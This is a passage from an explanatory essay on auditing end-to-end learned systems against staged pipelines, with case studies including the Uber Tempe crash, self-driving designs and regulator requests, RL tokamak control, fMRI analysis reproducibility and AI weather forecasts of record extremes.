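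| Tracking | Each object's past positions and speed | Compare them with GPS records from a second test car |
| Prediction | Each object's expected path | Compare it with where the object was three seconds later |
| Planning | The car's intended path and speed | Apply a braking-distance rule |
| Actuation | Steering, throttle and braking | Compare the requested deceleration with the measured one |

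The braking-distance rule comes from school physics. A car moving at speed v that brakes with a constant deceleration a stops within

d = v²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the stopping distance is 29 metres. A plan to hold that speed until the car is 20 metres from a stationary obstacle in its lane therefore fails the test. But the rule relies on the detector to locate obstacles. If the detector missed a pedestrian, a plan to drive straight through her would pass, so engineers have to test the earlier stages too.

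### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel. Uber gave the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) the software's records and a playback of the sensor data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

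| Seconds before impact | Class given to the pedestrian | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and left lane | None |
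| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around her; suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

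The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her, so the sensors were not the problem. Judging by the log, the fault was in prediction. After nearly every change in how it classified her, the software predicted that she would stay where she was. The NTSB traced this to a rule that made the software stop using an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed.

Suppose the software locates an object 6.0 metres to the left of the car's path and, one second later, 4.6 metres to the left. The object is moving toward the path at 1.4 metres per second and, at that speed, will reach it in about 3.3 seconds. If the software changes the object's class at the second reading and discards the first reading, it has only one position left and can't calculate a speed.

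Even when the software briefly kept the same classification for the woman, it wrongly predicted that she would pass beside the car, because it expected vehicles and bicycles to travel along their lane. It also was not designed to expect that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be crossing the road.

The log also shows that braking was late by design. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber told investigators that it had feared false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software would only sound an alarm and slow the car gradually.

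The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much each fault mattered. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 47 metres from the point of collision. Within Uber's braking limits it could have stopped in about 42 metres, so a correct prediction at that moment would have been just early enough. At 1.2 seconds, only about 22 metres remained. Removing the one-second delay while keeping the limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to the low or middle 30s. Correcting the prediction would therefore have helped far more than removing the delay.

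Uber changed both. Its new software kept an object's history when the object's class changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked in emergencies without waiting. In Uber's own simulation using the recorded data, the new software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is good evidence that the whole update would have prevented the crash, but the update also contained other changes, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of each fix.

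The software faults were only part of the explanation. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. Investigators can't learn from a log of the software's stages why the company thought that was safe enough.

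Uber's accident record would not have revealed the faulty rule either. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* counts 37 earlier crashes and incidents in which Uber's cars were driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car hit something in only two. Because the system was built in stages, an engineer who thought to check could have found the rule without any crash, by having someone push a bicycle across a test track and reading the predicted path.

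### From camera images to a path

An end-to-end driving model takes recent camera images and outputs either steering and pedal commands or a path, meaning the car's positions over the next few seconds. In the simplest form of training, developers use recordings of human drivers and adjust the network to minimise

L = Σₜ |p̂ₜ − pₜ|²

where p̂ₜ is the position that the network predicts for time t and pₜ is where the human driver's car actually was. Pedestrians don't appear in this formula. The network has to respond to them, because human drivers brake for them, but nobody specifies how it should represent them.

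A path is easier to check than a steering command. Before the car follows a path, other software can test whether the path crosses a kerb on the map or requires harder braking than the car can manage. To test for collisions, that software also needs the positions of other road users.

If such a network had been driving in Tempe, investigators could have seen that it planned to continue straight ahead. They would not have known whether it had failed to respond to the woman or had responded as if she would stop. They could have edited the recording and rerun the network, such as by removing the bicycle or moving her to a crosswalk. If the network braked once the bicycle was gone, the bicycle had contributed to the failure. But investigators would have had to guess which edits to try, and no edit would show them a rule they could read and correct. Developers would probably have retrained the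 network on more examples and then retested all its driving, since retraining can change how it behaves in other situations.

### The case against object lists

The Tempe crash also supports the case of developers who want to abandon hand-defined objects. Uber's software had classes for vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles, and a woman walking beside a bicycle did not fit neatly into any of them. The attempt to classify her erased her tracking history. A network trained directly on driving could learn to slow down for her without first classifying her.

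Object lists also leave things out, such as whether a pedestrian is looking at his phone. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, argues that no list of variables is enough for good driving, because there is "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer" (Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). Waymo instead lets training determine what to record about each object. For a pedestrian, the resulting numbers might include the position of the head, arms and legs.

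Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told a conference that Tesla had used a modular design because it was "so much easier to debug", but that putting human values into code had proved very difficult. A programmer writing a planner has to decide, for instance, how much passenger discomfort is worth a small reduction in risk. Human drivers routinely make such trade-offs without putting a number on them, and a network can learn from what they do.

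These are good arguments against giving the planner only a short list written by hand, but weaker ones against keeping any output that people can check. Uber fixed the problem of erased history by changing a rule and kept its object classes.

### What Tesla, Wayve and Waymo keep

All three companies now train their driving networks end to end, but they differ in how much they expose. Tesla replaced the older code in Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driving system for customers' cars, with a single network. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy contrasts this with the approach of rivals that separate perception, planning and control.

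Tesla's engineers can apparently still get readable outputs from the network. In his summary of a talk by Elluswamy, the Tesla commentator Sawyer Merritt says these include road boundaries, objects, signs, traffic lights and answers to questions about why the car did something. By his account, the outputs help engineers debug but don't control the car. If this second-hand account is right, they are like the chemical plant's separate temperature display. An engineer could see "red light" in the output even though the car had planned its path through the junction without using that output.

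Wayve, a British company, also trains one large network for the whole driving task. It sells its system to carmakers, and Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* names Nissan as a customer. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" beside the main model. Understanding AI could find no details of how this sub-system works, so outsiders have little basis for judging what it would catch.

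Waymo has published more about its design. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a second uses camera images to interpret unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire. A third uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's path. Training signals pass through all three. The networks exchange latent representations, but the system also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in a form that other software can check.

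Engineers can therefore compare the object list with a scene whose contents they know, much as they would in a staged system. But an accurate list doesn't guarantee a good path, because the path also depends on the latent representations. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) therefore describes a separate validation layer on the car that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a backstop if a path breaks them.

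The protection this layer adds depends on where it gets its information. If it uses the same object list as the planner, it will also miss any pedestrian missing from that list. A similar concern applies to the Critic, the model Waymo uses to look for bad driving in its records. Waymo says that without a good Critic, its driving model might be "grading its own homework". But Waymo adapted both models from the same foundation model, so they may share some blind spots.

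The same post also criticises the old pipeline, complaining of "modular spaghetti" and "brittle human priors" in systems made of many small specialised models. Waymo also objects to using a single network with nothing to check it. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that rivals' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems creates risks because even the best models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, but its design suggests that a system can be trained end to end and still keep a checkable list of objects. This doesn't settle whether the safety of any of these systems can instead be shown by counting miles.

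### What US investigators have asked Tesla for

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has asked Tesla for much of what the NTSB obtained from Uber. One investigation concerns cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane while FSD was on. When NHTSA sent *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) in December 2025, it had 62 complaints, 14 incident reports from companies and four media reports.

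The letter requires Tesla to provide a timeline of each alleged crash, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. The timeline must cover how the system perceived and classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether it did so correctly, and whether its perception conflicted with the map. It must also include the system's planned movements, what the system showed the driver, and what the driver did. From these records, an investigator could tell whether a car misread a red light or read it correctly and drove on.

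If the traffic-light reading is only a debugging output, though, it can't show why the car kept going. An auditor could edit the light in the recorded video from red to green and see whether the planned path changes. Tesla's original deadline for answering NHTSA was 19 January 2026, and the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave it more time for some answers.

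In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA opened a second investigation, which deals with glare, fog and dust. It upgraded the investigation in 2026. Tesla had begun moving from cameras plus radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and had added software to detect when the cameras couldn't see well enough. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* quotes the agency's finding that in several of the crashes, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle". So investigators could still learn something about detection and tracking from these cars' records.

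For nine crashes, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requests vehicle logs, video with and without annotations, and renderings of the planned path and nearby road users. It also asks how far away the sensors can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Finally, it requests all material underlying an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency thinks is relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

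In the letter, NHTSA treats the poor-visibility detector much like a stage in an old pipeline. It asks how often two versions, Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, warned correctly, raised false alarms and failed to warn when they should have. Suppose a detector is tested on 100 foggy scenes and 900 clear ones, and warns in 80 of the foggy scenes and 45 of the clear ones. It has missed 20% of the foggy scenes and raised false alarms in 5% of the clear ones. Anyone with the labelled scenes can repeat that test, even if the network that steers the car is opaque.

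On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), of the technical data Tesla had used to certify the cars. The audit concerns compliance with vehicle standards, not the driving network, but the network's records are more important in these cars because passengers cannot take over in the usual way. In Tempe, an attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash despite the software's faults.

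### How engineers control a plasma

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, an extremely hot gas of charged particles, away from its walls. Engineers change the plasma's position and shape by adjusting the voltages on coils around the chamber. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its performance but makes it unstable. A one-millimetre vertical displacement that doubled every five milliseconds would grow to more than six centimetres in 30 milliseconds. No person could approve each correction, so engineers check the controller before a run and study its records afterwards.

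Ordinary instruments can't survive inside the hot plasma, so sensors around it measure the magnetic field and the magnetic flux. The conventional controller uses these measurements to estimate the plasma's shape, a step called equilibrium reconstruction. It looks for a flux map ψ that satisfies the Grad–Shafranov equation:

R ∂/∂R[(1/R) ∂ψ/∂R] + ∂²ψ/∂Z² = −μ₀R² dp/dψ − F dF/dψ

Here R is the distance from the machine's central axis, Z is the height, μ₀ is a physical constant, p is the plasma's pressure, and F is R multiplied by the strength of the magnetic field running the long way around the doughnut. The equation describes a plasma whose outward pressure balances the magnetic forces. The software adjusts p and F until the flux map predicts the sensor readings as closely as possible. The plasma's boundary is the outermost closed contour of ψ that doesn't touch the wall.

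An engineer can then examine the residual at each sensor, which is usually large for a probe that has drifted. The boundary is also given in centimetres, so people can compare it with camera images or the shape they asked for.

Separate feedback loops then control the plasma's current, its position and its shape. A typical loop calculates

V = K_p e + K_i ∫e dt

where V is the voltage it requests, e is the difference between the target and the estimate, and K_p and K_i are fixed numbers. Suppose a constant force holds the plasma one centimetre too low. The first term may settle at a voltage that only balances this force, leaving the plasma where it is. The second term keeps growing for as long as the error lasts, so it eventually removes it. If the plasma oscillates vertically, an engineer can examine the vertical loop and reduce its K_p.

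### One network for all the coils

In 2022, Degrave and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center replaced this chain on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. Their network received 92 measurements of magnetic flux, fields and coil currents and set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. They trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where it tried many actions and got a higher score when the results were closer to the goal. The conventional controller still started each plasma before handing over to the network.

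The network did not need a reconstruction of the plasma to choose its voltages, so the control calculation no longer included an estimated boundary or sensor residuals for engineers to check. A drifting probe could change the voltages without first producing a visible mismatch. Engineers also lost the separate control loops for the plasma's height and shape. If one coil's voltage rose sharply, they could not tell from the network whether the change was meant to correct height or shape, because the same weights handled both.

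Several other checks remained. Before connecting the network to the machine, engineers could test it in the simulator, where they knew the plasma's exact boundary at every moment. They ended simulated runs that exceeded operating limits, such as the maximum coil current, so that the network would learn to stay within those limits. The real coils and power supplies also had limits, which applied whatever the network requested.

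Engineers can still do the reconstruction after the run, and this is the most useful check that remains. The sensors record the same data, and the Grad–Shafranov equation still applies. Degrave and colleagues used reconstructions to measure how closely the plasma had followed its targets. An engineer could also run one alongside the network and stop the experiment if the boundary moved too far. Reconstruction provides an independent measurement of the outcome, but it can't explain why the network set a particular voltage.

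Crash investigators can run a separate object detector on a car's recorded video to show that a pedestrian was visible. But they have no equation for calculating the path the car should have taken, and no simple equivalent of the target shape that engineers use to score a plasma controller.

In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) addressed three drawbacks of the original control method: limited accuracy, a lasting error in the plasma's final state, and long training times for new tasks. They improved the network and its training and tested the result on TCV. In a conventional control loop, the integral term removes a lasting error like this one. But the controller needs an explicit estimate of the error to use that term, which is one reason to keep a defined quantity in the loop.

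Another team moved further from reconstruction on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) presents speed as a main advantage of omitting this step, along with flexibility across different kinds of plasma. The controllers reached their targets in the first experimental run without further tuning. Control quality depended strongly on whether the simulator reproduced changes in properties such as the plasma's temperature and density as well as its magnetic field. A controller trained without a reconstruction therefore depends more on the simulator, and engineers have to audit the simulator's physics to know where the controller might fail.

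*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites studies of the approach for EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U in China and KSTAR in South Korea. These studies don't all remove the same steps. The EAST study applies reinforcement learning to isoflux control, which aims to equalize the magnetic flux at chosen points on the intended plasma boundary. An engineer can check the flux differences between those points whether a formula or a network sets the voltages.

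*An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) builds its network around the physical equation used in reconstruction. The equation is usually used to calculate the plasma shape from the currents, but the network calculates the currents that would produce a desired shape. Experiments on TCV achieved precise shapes, and in simulation a single network handled many different ones. The paper also raises the possibility of accurate control without magnetic sensors inside the vessel, which would be useful in a reactor because radiation damages sensors and they are difficult to replace. But engineers would then have fewer readings for a reconstruction after the run, so they could check less reliably whether the plasma had been where the controller was meant to put it.

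## Does the loss matter if old pipelines were hard to audit and results can be tested?

A sceptic could accept every loss described so far and still think it unimportant. Staged pipelines may never have been as easy to check as their diagrams suggest, because people tune the stages until the output looks right and rarely have time to examine the intermediate numbers. And if a system's results are good enough, there may be little reason to look inside it. Doctors prescribed aspirin because it helped their patients, and they did so for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works.

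### Two wrong stages and a right answer

Stages tuned by hand can have errors that cancel out, called compensating errors, just as jointly trained stages can. Suppose an engineer at the chemical plant doesn't know that the sensor reads 10% too high, and corrects the final rate by adjusting the second stage to give 1.00 at 66 °C. The final rate is now correct even though both stages are wrong.

They cause trouble when something changes. If the tank heats to 80 °C, the first stage reports 88 °C and the second gives a rate of 2^2.2, or 4.6, when the true rate is 4.0. If a technician replaces the faulty sensor, the computed rate at 60 °C falls to 0.66, so a correct repair makes the result a third too low. Testing the output at 60 °C would not have revealed either problem, but a reference thermometer would have shown the 6 °C gap. The sceptic is right that a number labelled "temperature" can be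 wrong for years, but someone can find the error by comparing the number with a thermometer reading, because it is supposed to be a temperature.

Climate modellers deliberately tune their models. A cloud is much smaller than a typical model's grid cells, so modellers represent clouds with simplified formulas. Some parameters in these formulas can't be measured directly, and modellers adjust them until the whole model matches known quantities, such as the balance between the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it sends back to space.

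Suppose clouds cover 60% of the sky and reflect 40% of the sunlight that hits them, which is 24% of all sunlight. A model whose clouds cover 50% of the sky and reflect 48% of the sunlight that hits them also gives 24%. If warming then clears clouds from 5% of the sky, reflected sunlight falls by 2 percentage points on the real Earth and by 2.4 in the model, so the model exaggerates the change by a fifth. Nam, Bony and colleagues (2012) found this kind of error in models' low tropical clouds and called it the "too few, too bright" problem.

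Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue that the modules of a climate model interact so closely, and contain so many old patches written to fit one another, that scientists can't assign an error to any single module. Comparing the model's output with data therefore tests only the model as a whole. If they are right, having separate modules named "ocean" and "clouds" does little to help an auditor find the source of an error.

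O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that climate scientists do succeed in diagnosing errors, despite the models' complexity. He suggests that they state in advance which errors they expect and compile an "error repertoire". In one common experiment, scientists run the atmosphere model alone, using observed sea temperatures. If a rainfall error remains, the simulated ocean probably didn't cause it. The test can mislead, because an atmosphere model tuned to offset an ocean error may get worse when that error is removed, just as the plant's adjusted rate formula did. But scientists can run the test only because sea temperature passes between the modules as a defined quantity.

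### Seventy analyses of the same brain scans

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Software corrects the scans for head movement, aligns them across people and smooths them. For each voxel, a small cube of brain, it then calculates how closely the signal follows the task. Voxels, or clusters of neighbouring voxels, that pass a final threshold count as active.

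Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions about gambles. Each team tested nine hypotheses about which brain regions would respond, and no two teams used the same workflow. 84% of teams said yes to one hypothesis and only 6% said yes to each of three others, but for the remaining five the share was between 21% and 37%. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority. If teams had answered at random, about half would have.

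This is good evidence for the sceptic. Every team had a staged pipeline with defined quantities, yet an auditor could have followed one team's steps, found each reasonable, and never learned that other reasonable steps led to the opposite answer.

The teams also submitted their statistical maps from before the final threshold, and these agreed more than their answers did. For each hypothesis, a large group of teams had similar maps but did not all give the same answer. The answers varied about as much when the researchers applied the same threshold and region definitions to every team's maps, so the choice of threshold was not the only cause.

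The maps also exposed some plain mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams' maps were nearly the reverse of the majority's. Four of those teams had used models that failed to separate the response to the size of a gain from the brain's general response to the task. With only yes-or-no answers, nobody could have distinguished those teams from others that had chosen a stricter threshold.

Agreement was somewhat higher in *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a similar study of a technique that measures brain activity with light. At least 80% of its analysis groups agreed on five of seven group-level hypotheses, compared with four of nine in the fMRI study. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (Germani, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) provides the results of 24 typical fMRI pipelines run on the same 1,080 people to help researchers identify which choices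 cause the disagreement.

### How researchers found the false positives

The usual reply to the sceptic is that people found such faults because they could rerun the stages separately. The best-known fault in fMRI software only partly supports that reply.

In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) ran three million analyses with the three main fMRI packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. They took scans of healthy people at rest and tested for the effects of a task nobody had done, or for differences between two random groups. Any "significant" result was therefore false, and the packages were supposed to produce one in only 5% of analyses. Their preprint, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), reports false-positive rates of up to 60% for tests on clusters with a lenient threshold.

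The team tested outcomes by running each package from beginning to end on data for which they knew the right answer, and they could have tested a neural network the same way. The stages could be inspected, but nobody had found a 15-year-old error in AFNI's cluster program until the team's tests exposed it.

They needed the intermediate quantities to find the causes. Tests on single voxels gave too few false positives, if anything, so the fault lay in how the software tested clusters. The packages modeled the similarity between voxels as falling off with distance along a Gaussian curve. The team measured the real curve and found a much longer tail, which meant that noise produced large clusters more often than the Gaussian curve predicted. False clusters were also most common where the maps were smoothest, although the software treated smoothness as equal everywhere. The AFNI error added to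 the problem by making the software underestimate how often noise would produce a large cluster.

Finally, the team replaced the faulty step with a permutation test, which reshuffles the data many times to see how large a cluster can arise by chance. This brought false positives close to 5% in comparisons of two groups but sometimes failed in tests of a single group. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, attributed that problem to an earlier stage, which had left traces of bodily processes in the scans. Cleaning the data and testing for changes in both directions corrected the false positive rates. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, pointed to another early choice that affects the cluster results, the resolution to which the software resamples the images.

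AFNI's developers thought critics had exaggerated the problem. In *Clusters 2017* (2017), they object to summarising the results by the worst rate and describe their error as not very important. Flandin and Friston, in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, point out that the cluster tests failed only with a lenient threshold and that this weakness was already well known. That is a fair defence of the theory, but Eklund and colleagues estimate that at least 10% of 23,000 published fMRI studies had used the worst setting, which means more than 2,000 studies relied on a checkable stage with a fault that specialists already knew about.

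If a network that mapped scans directly to "active" or "inactive" had failed the same test, its developers could have made it stricter until only 5% of analyses of resting scans gave a false positive. But they would not have learned why it failed, and readers of older papers would have had no threshold to look up when deciding which results to doubt.

### How soon the truth arrives

Outcome tests also have an advantage over checks on each stage, because they cover the whole system, including interactions that nobody thought to examine. They can establish more when people learn the right answer quickly, often and reliably.

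| System | When people learn the right answer | How often | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday weather forecast | Within days | Every day, worldwide | Good, from thousands of stations |
| Plasma controller | After the run | Every run | Good, from a separate reconstruction |
| Predicted drug pose | After laboratory work | Only for molecules that chemists choose to test | Good |
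| Accelerated MRI scan | Often never | When a doctor orders another scan or a biopsy | Mixed |
| Fatal car crash | At once | About once per 92 million miles for US drivers | Good |
| Climate projection | After decades | Once | Good, but too late to correct the model |

The number of tests can also overstate the evidence for a model's accuracy. Co-folding models scored well on thousands of protein–ligand complexes partly because many of these resembled their training data, so the scores are weaker evidence of accuracy on an unusual protein.

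### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is

P = e^(−λn)

To be 95% confident that a fleet's rate is below λ, its developers need P to be no more than 0.05:

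n = −ln(0.05)/λ = 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A single death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

In 2026, Waymo reported more than 200 million fully autonomous miles. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about 2.2 deaths in 200 million miles, with an 11% chance of none. So even no deaths over that distance wouldn't show with 95% confidence that the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. The human rate also covers rural roads and motorways, old cars and drunk drivers, so it isn't a close match for robotaxis in cities.

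Less severe crashes provide evidence much sooner. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. This is strong evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers overall, and investigators didn't need to see inside the network to get it. It is weaker evidence about deaths, which could have different causes from most injuries.

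The evidence also applies only to the software that drove those miles, and Waymo has changed its software and vehicles over that time. If its developers restart the count after every update, they will never reach 275 million miles, but if they keep counting, they are assuming that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Waymo's miles provide no evidence about the safety of another company's new system.

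The same formula applies to medical images. To show with 95% confidence that a reconstruction network hides a lesion in fewer than one scan in 1,000, a hospital would need about 3,000 scans without such an error, each with a trustworthy reference. Many clinical studies of accelerated MRI have included fewer than 100 patients.

### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Weather forecasters have far more results to learn from, but most of those results concern ordinary weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked at events in 2018 and 2020 that broke the local 1979–2017 record for the calendar month. They counted 162,751 heat records on land in 2020, with each grid cell and time counted separately.

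Across all weather conditions, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi were usually more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. But HRES was better on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft limit.

A score based only on days when a record occurred can favour a model that predicts too many records. A forecaster who predicted a heat record every day would never miss one. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, therefore also counted false alarms. Their results for heat records in 2022 were:

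| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for every 100 that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 152 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 37 |

For every 100 heat records, HRES missed 47 and raised 99 false alarms, while Aurora missed 73 and raised 11. Aurora is therefore better unless a miss is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm, which might well be true for a city that opens cooling centres when forecasters expect a record. Biegert and colleagues found that HRES did better on a score that ignores false alarms and usually did worse on one that penalises them heavily. But HRES had also done better in tests by Zhang and colleagues that took false alarms into account, so the choice of score may not explain the whole disagreement.

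Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object to the comparison because training on squared error blurs an AI model's forecasts of extremes, whereas HRES predicts one possible outcome. They compared ensembles instead, using two newer AI systems, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2. Between 39% and 45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles.

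A simple statistical correction to ECMWF's ensemble reduced its misses to 9–16%, so much of the gap came from an error that weather services already know how to correct. But the AI ensembles still gave better probabilities for records than the corrected ECMWF ensemble. This is the strongest evidence so far that AI systems can forecast record heat well, and it contradicts any general claim that they can't predict extremes.

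It also shows how uncertain the right answer can be. Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against two standard estimates of past weather, ECMWF's operational analysis and the ERA5 reanalysis. The operational analysis contained 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI systems did clearly better when judged by the operational analysis, on which their developers had trained them, but the results were mixed when judged by ERA5. When checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles again did better, although they still missed 50–52% of station records, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's.

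The study covers one year and one variable, so it doesn't settle the question for wind, heavy rain or tropical cyclones. All the forecasts started from ECMWF's conventional analysis, so the results support replacing the forecast model but provide little evidence about systems such as AI-DOP that also skip the analysis.

A local heat record may not be new to a network, which may have learned from similar heat elsewhere. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by removing the strongest storms, Categories 3 to 5, from a network's training data. The retrained network could not forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network could still forecast them there because it had learned from storms in other basins. An ordinary accuracy score would not show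 which kinds of storm were missing from the training data.

### When outcome tests are enough

For everyday temperature forecasts, a weather service could reasonably choose a network on its results alone. If the forecasts got worse, it would find out within weeks and could switch back. Fusion engineers can judge a plasma controller in much the same way, as long as they keep the sensors needed for a separate reconstruction. Both groups would still want intermediate quantities for repairs, but they don't need them to tell whether the system works.

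Climate projections are at the other extreme. Beucler and colleagues note that data for many future conditions don't exist yet, and that nobody will ever observe some of the alternatives scientists want to compare. A model can match past temperatures because its errors cancel out, so scientists also need to examine the processes that produce the match.

Driving and medical imaging lie between these cases. Outcome tests can show that a system does well on average, but they take a long time to reveal a rare, serious fault. Intermediate quantities can provide evidence faster. Uber's engineers, for example, could have scored every path that the software predicted for a pedestrian. If 100 cars each passed 50 pedestrians a day, they would have 5,000 daily checks, including some on people pushing bicycles. Developers of an end-to-end car can count hard braking and near misses instead. But a car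 that fails to notice a pedestrian may not brake, and if she steps back in time, its records may contain nothing unusual.

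## Do physics constraints bring the lost checks back?

Developers who give up separate stages can still build known physics into a learned model. They can make an MRI network's output agree with the scanner's readings, or make a climate network conserve energy. These constraints remove some errors, but they don't necessarily give an auditor anything to check, because a model built to satisfy a physical law will satisfy it even when its other outputs are wrong.

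### Three ways to add physics

Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two pixels, and the sum is 10. A network estimates the pixels as 2 and 6, which add up to 8.

One remedy is to penalise such mistakes during training, by adding a term to the loss:

L = prediction error + λ(x₁ + x₂ − 10)²

Here x₁ and x₂ are the pixel values, and λ sets how much a wrong sum counts. The proposal (2, 6) adds 4λ to the loss, so training pushes the network towards the right sum. But the penalty applies only during training, so the network can still get the sum wrong for a new patient.

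An exact correction acts every time the model runs. Here it would split the missing 2 equally between the pixels, giving (3, 7). Developers can also choose a design that makes violations impossible, as chemists do when they derive forces from an energy.

In a hybrid design, an equation solver does part of the calculation and a network does the rest. For example, a solver might compute how air and moisture move around the globe while a network estimates the effects of clouds.

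An exact constraint is useful only if the law it enforces applies to the system being modeled. *Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one family of networks, designed to conserve a quantity, can't represent sources, sinks or flow across a boundary. Such a network would predict a constant amount of water in a leaking tank.

### What agreement with the measurements proves

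In medical imaging, data consistency means that the image agrees with the scanner's readings. Çukur, Dar and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* that purely data-driven networks have no explicit mechanism for enforcing it. Physics-guided networks alternate between a learned step that improves the image and a step that brings it closer to the readings. Diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, can apply a similar correction after each denoising step.

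If y is the measurements, A is the forward model written as a matrix, and x is the network's image, the exact correction is

x′ = x + A⁺(y − Ax)

where A⁺, the pseudoinverse of A, finds the smallest change to the image that accounts for the residual y − Ax. As long as some image can reproduce the measurements exactly, AA⁺ leaves the residual unchanged, so

Ax′ = Ax + (y − Ax) = y

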